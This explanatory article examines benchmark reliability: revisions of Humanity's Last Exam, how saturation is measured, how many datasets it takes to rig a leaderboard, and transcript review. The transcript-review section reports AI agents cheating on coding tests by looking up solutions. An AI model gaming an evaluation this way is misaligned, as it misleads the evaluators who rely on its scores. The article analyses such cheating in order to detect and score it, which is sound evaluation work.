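Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions in many subjects, now exists in several versions. According to Scale Labs, the benchmark's makers used models with web search to find questions that were too easy to look up, and replaced some of them with questions from a reserve pool. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) later checked the whole benchmark in *HLE-Verified*. They accepted only 641 questions unchanged, repaired 1,170 and marked 689 as uncertain. Seven models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the revision, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the problem or the answer had been wrong.

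The team works at Alibaba, and some members belong to the group that builds the Qwen models. The team used answers from several leading models to help find faulty questions. Human experts made the final decisions, but the revision may still favor answers on which models tend to agree.

The benchmark's makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns that its scores on this set are not directly comparable with its earlier ones. The earlier scores came from 2,158 text-only questions, while 272 of the new questions include images. Models that can't process images are still graded on all 1,000, so without guessing they can score at most about 73%.

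### Saturation is a different failure

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 language model benchmarks. They calculated it as exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The result is 1 if the top five models tie, and close to 0 if the best clearly outscores the fifth-best. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, with values of at least 0.7.

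That count depends heavily on how the team estimated noise. The standard error of a score normally shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues treated a test of 10,000 questions as if it had only 100, to keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating. If the best model scores 90% on such a test and the fifth-best scores 88%, their index is 0.82, although the gap is about 4.5 standard errors when calculated from all 10,000 questions. When they tried other settings, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only about a fifth stayed in the same category out of five.

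Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant on its own. When the team analyzed all the factors together, age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The effect of test size is partly built into the formula, because more questions mean a smaller standard error. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to stay unsaturated longer than others of similar age.

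Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 benchmarks and found that hiding the test data made no measurable difference to saturation. They conclude that benchmark makers shouldn't rely on secrecy alone, but only four of the benchmarks were private, too few to detect a moderate benefit. The finding is also weak evidence about whether secrecy prevents gaming, since a benchmark can saturate even without gaming, when models have mastered the task.

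A benchmark is saturated when the top scores are too close to show which model is better. MNIST, a test of reading handwritten digits, is saturated because current methods can read the digits. A new benchmark can be gamed long before it is saturated if one developer trains on leaked answers. The scores may then be far apart, but partly for reasons other than ability. Unequal gaming can also hide saturation by separating models that would otherwise tie.

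A saturated benchmark needs harder questions or more of them. Just removing the easy ones adds no information. Artificial Analysis now uses 40 of the 70 problems in CritPt, a physics benchmark, leaving out 30 that seven leading models had solved in every attempt. If two of those models had solved 56 and 49 of the 70 problems, their scores would fall from 80% and 70% to 65% and 48%. The gap would widen from 10 points to 17.5, but the better model would still have solved seven more problems.

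### How many datasets does it take to rig a leaderboard?

How a leaderboard combines its tests affects how easily a developer can reach the top. In their May 2026 analysis, Gordienko and colleagues assume that training on a dataset raises a model's score on it to 100% and changes nothing else. To catch the leader on a leaderboard that averages scores, a model then needs total gains equal to its distance from the leader times the number of datasets. MMLU has 57 subjects, so a model 5 points behind needs 285 points in total. If it scores 40% in each of its five worst subjects, training on those would add 300 points.

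The team calculated the number of MMLU subjects needed for each of 22 models.

| How the leaderboard combines subjects | Subjects the median model needs |
|---|---|
| Average score | 16 |
| Median score | 23 |
| Who wins more subjects, for each pair of models | 29 |
| Average win rate against all models | 44.5 |

Win rates are harder to rig than average scores because they count whether a model beats its rivals in a subject, not by how much. Strong models need less help to reach the top under either method. About 14% of the models could top the averaged leaderboard by training on five subjects or fewer, compared with 5% under win rates, but 22 models are too few for precise estimates.

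Win rates are a poor way to follow progress because a model's win rate falls when better models join the leaderboard, even if the model itself hasn't changed. HELM, a collection of benchmarks from Stanford, originally used win rates, but its 2025 edition switched to average scores, partly because win rates depend on which models are being compared.

Real leaks often raise a score by less than the analysis assumes and may harm performance elsewhere, so rigging a leaderboard could take more datasets than the table suggests. But training on the test task could make rigging much easier, because practice with multiple-choice questions could raise scores in all 57 subjects at once, and no method of combining those scores would prevent that.

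### Reading the transcripts

With AI agents, evaluators can also check how a model got its result. Artificial Analysis scans the transcripts of agents working on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of changes to open-source software, and gives zero to any attempt it flags for looking up the solution. This keeps detected cheating from raising a score, but it has the same drawbacks as METR's standard rule, which counts detected cheating as failure.

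Evaluators can publish scores under several rules for handling cheating, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol, to show how much the choice of rule matters. The table shows three imaginary models.

| Model | Honest successes | Detected cheating | Range of possible scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5% | 50–55% |
| B | 45% | 15% | 45–60% |
| C | 61% | 2% | 61–63% |

Model C ranks first however the evaluator counts cheating, but that choice can change the order of A and B. If C is A's successor, it improved on A by between 6 and 13 points. These ranges account only for the cheating that the evaluator detected.

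### Levels, rankings and trends

Few of these methods protect all three uses of a score.

| Method | Level | Ranking | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private questions | Helps while they stay secret | Helps if no developer has special access | Helps if old models take them too |
| Renewed questions | Helps against leaks | Helps within each version | Needs a link between versions |
| Linking | Carries over old errors | Allows comparison across versions | Helps if anchor items stay secret |
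| Corrected answers | Helps | Often changes little | Needs old models rescored |
| Tune-before-test | Shows potential, not performance as sold | Helps against unequal practice | Helps against growing practice |
| Win rates | Doesn't help | Helps against training on a few datasets | Makes it harder to follow |
| Transcript review | Helps against detected cheating | Needs equal detection for all models | Needs equal detection over time |

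Keeping scores comparable across generations nearly always requires retesting old models, ideally on questions that neither they nor the new models have seen. An evaluator could keep a private reserve of such questions, covering a wide range of difficulty, and use some for each comparison. Questions sent to a developer's computers would then have to be retired, so the reserve would gradually run out.
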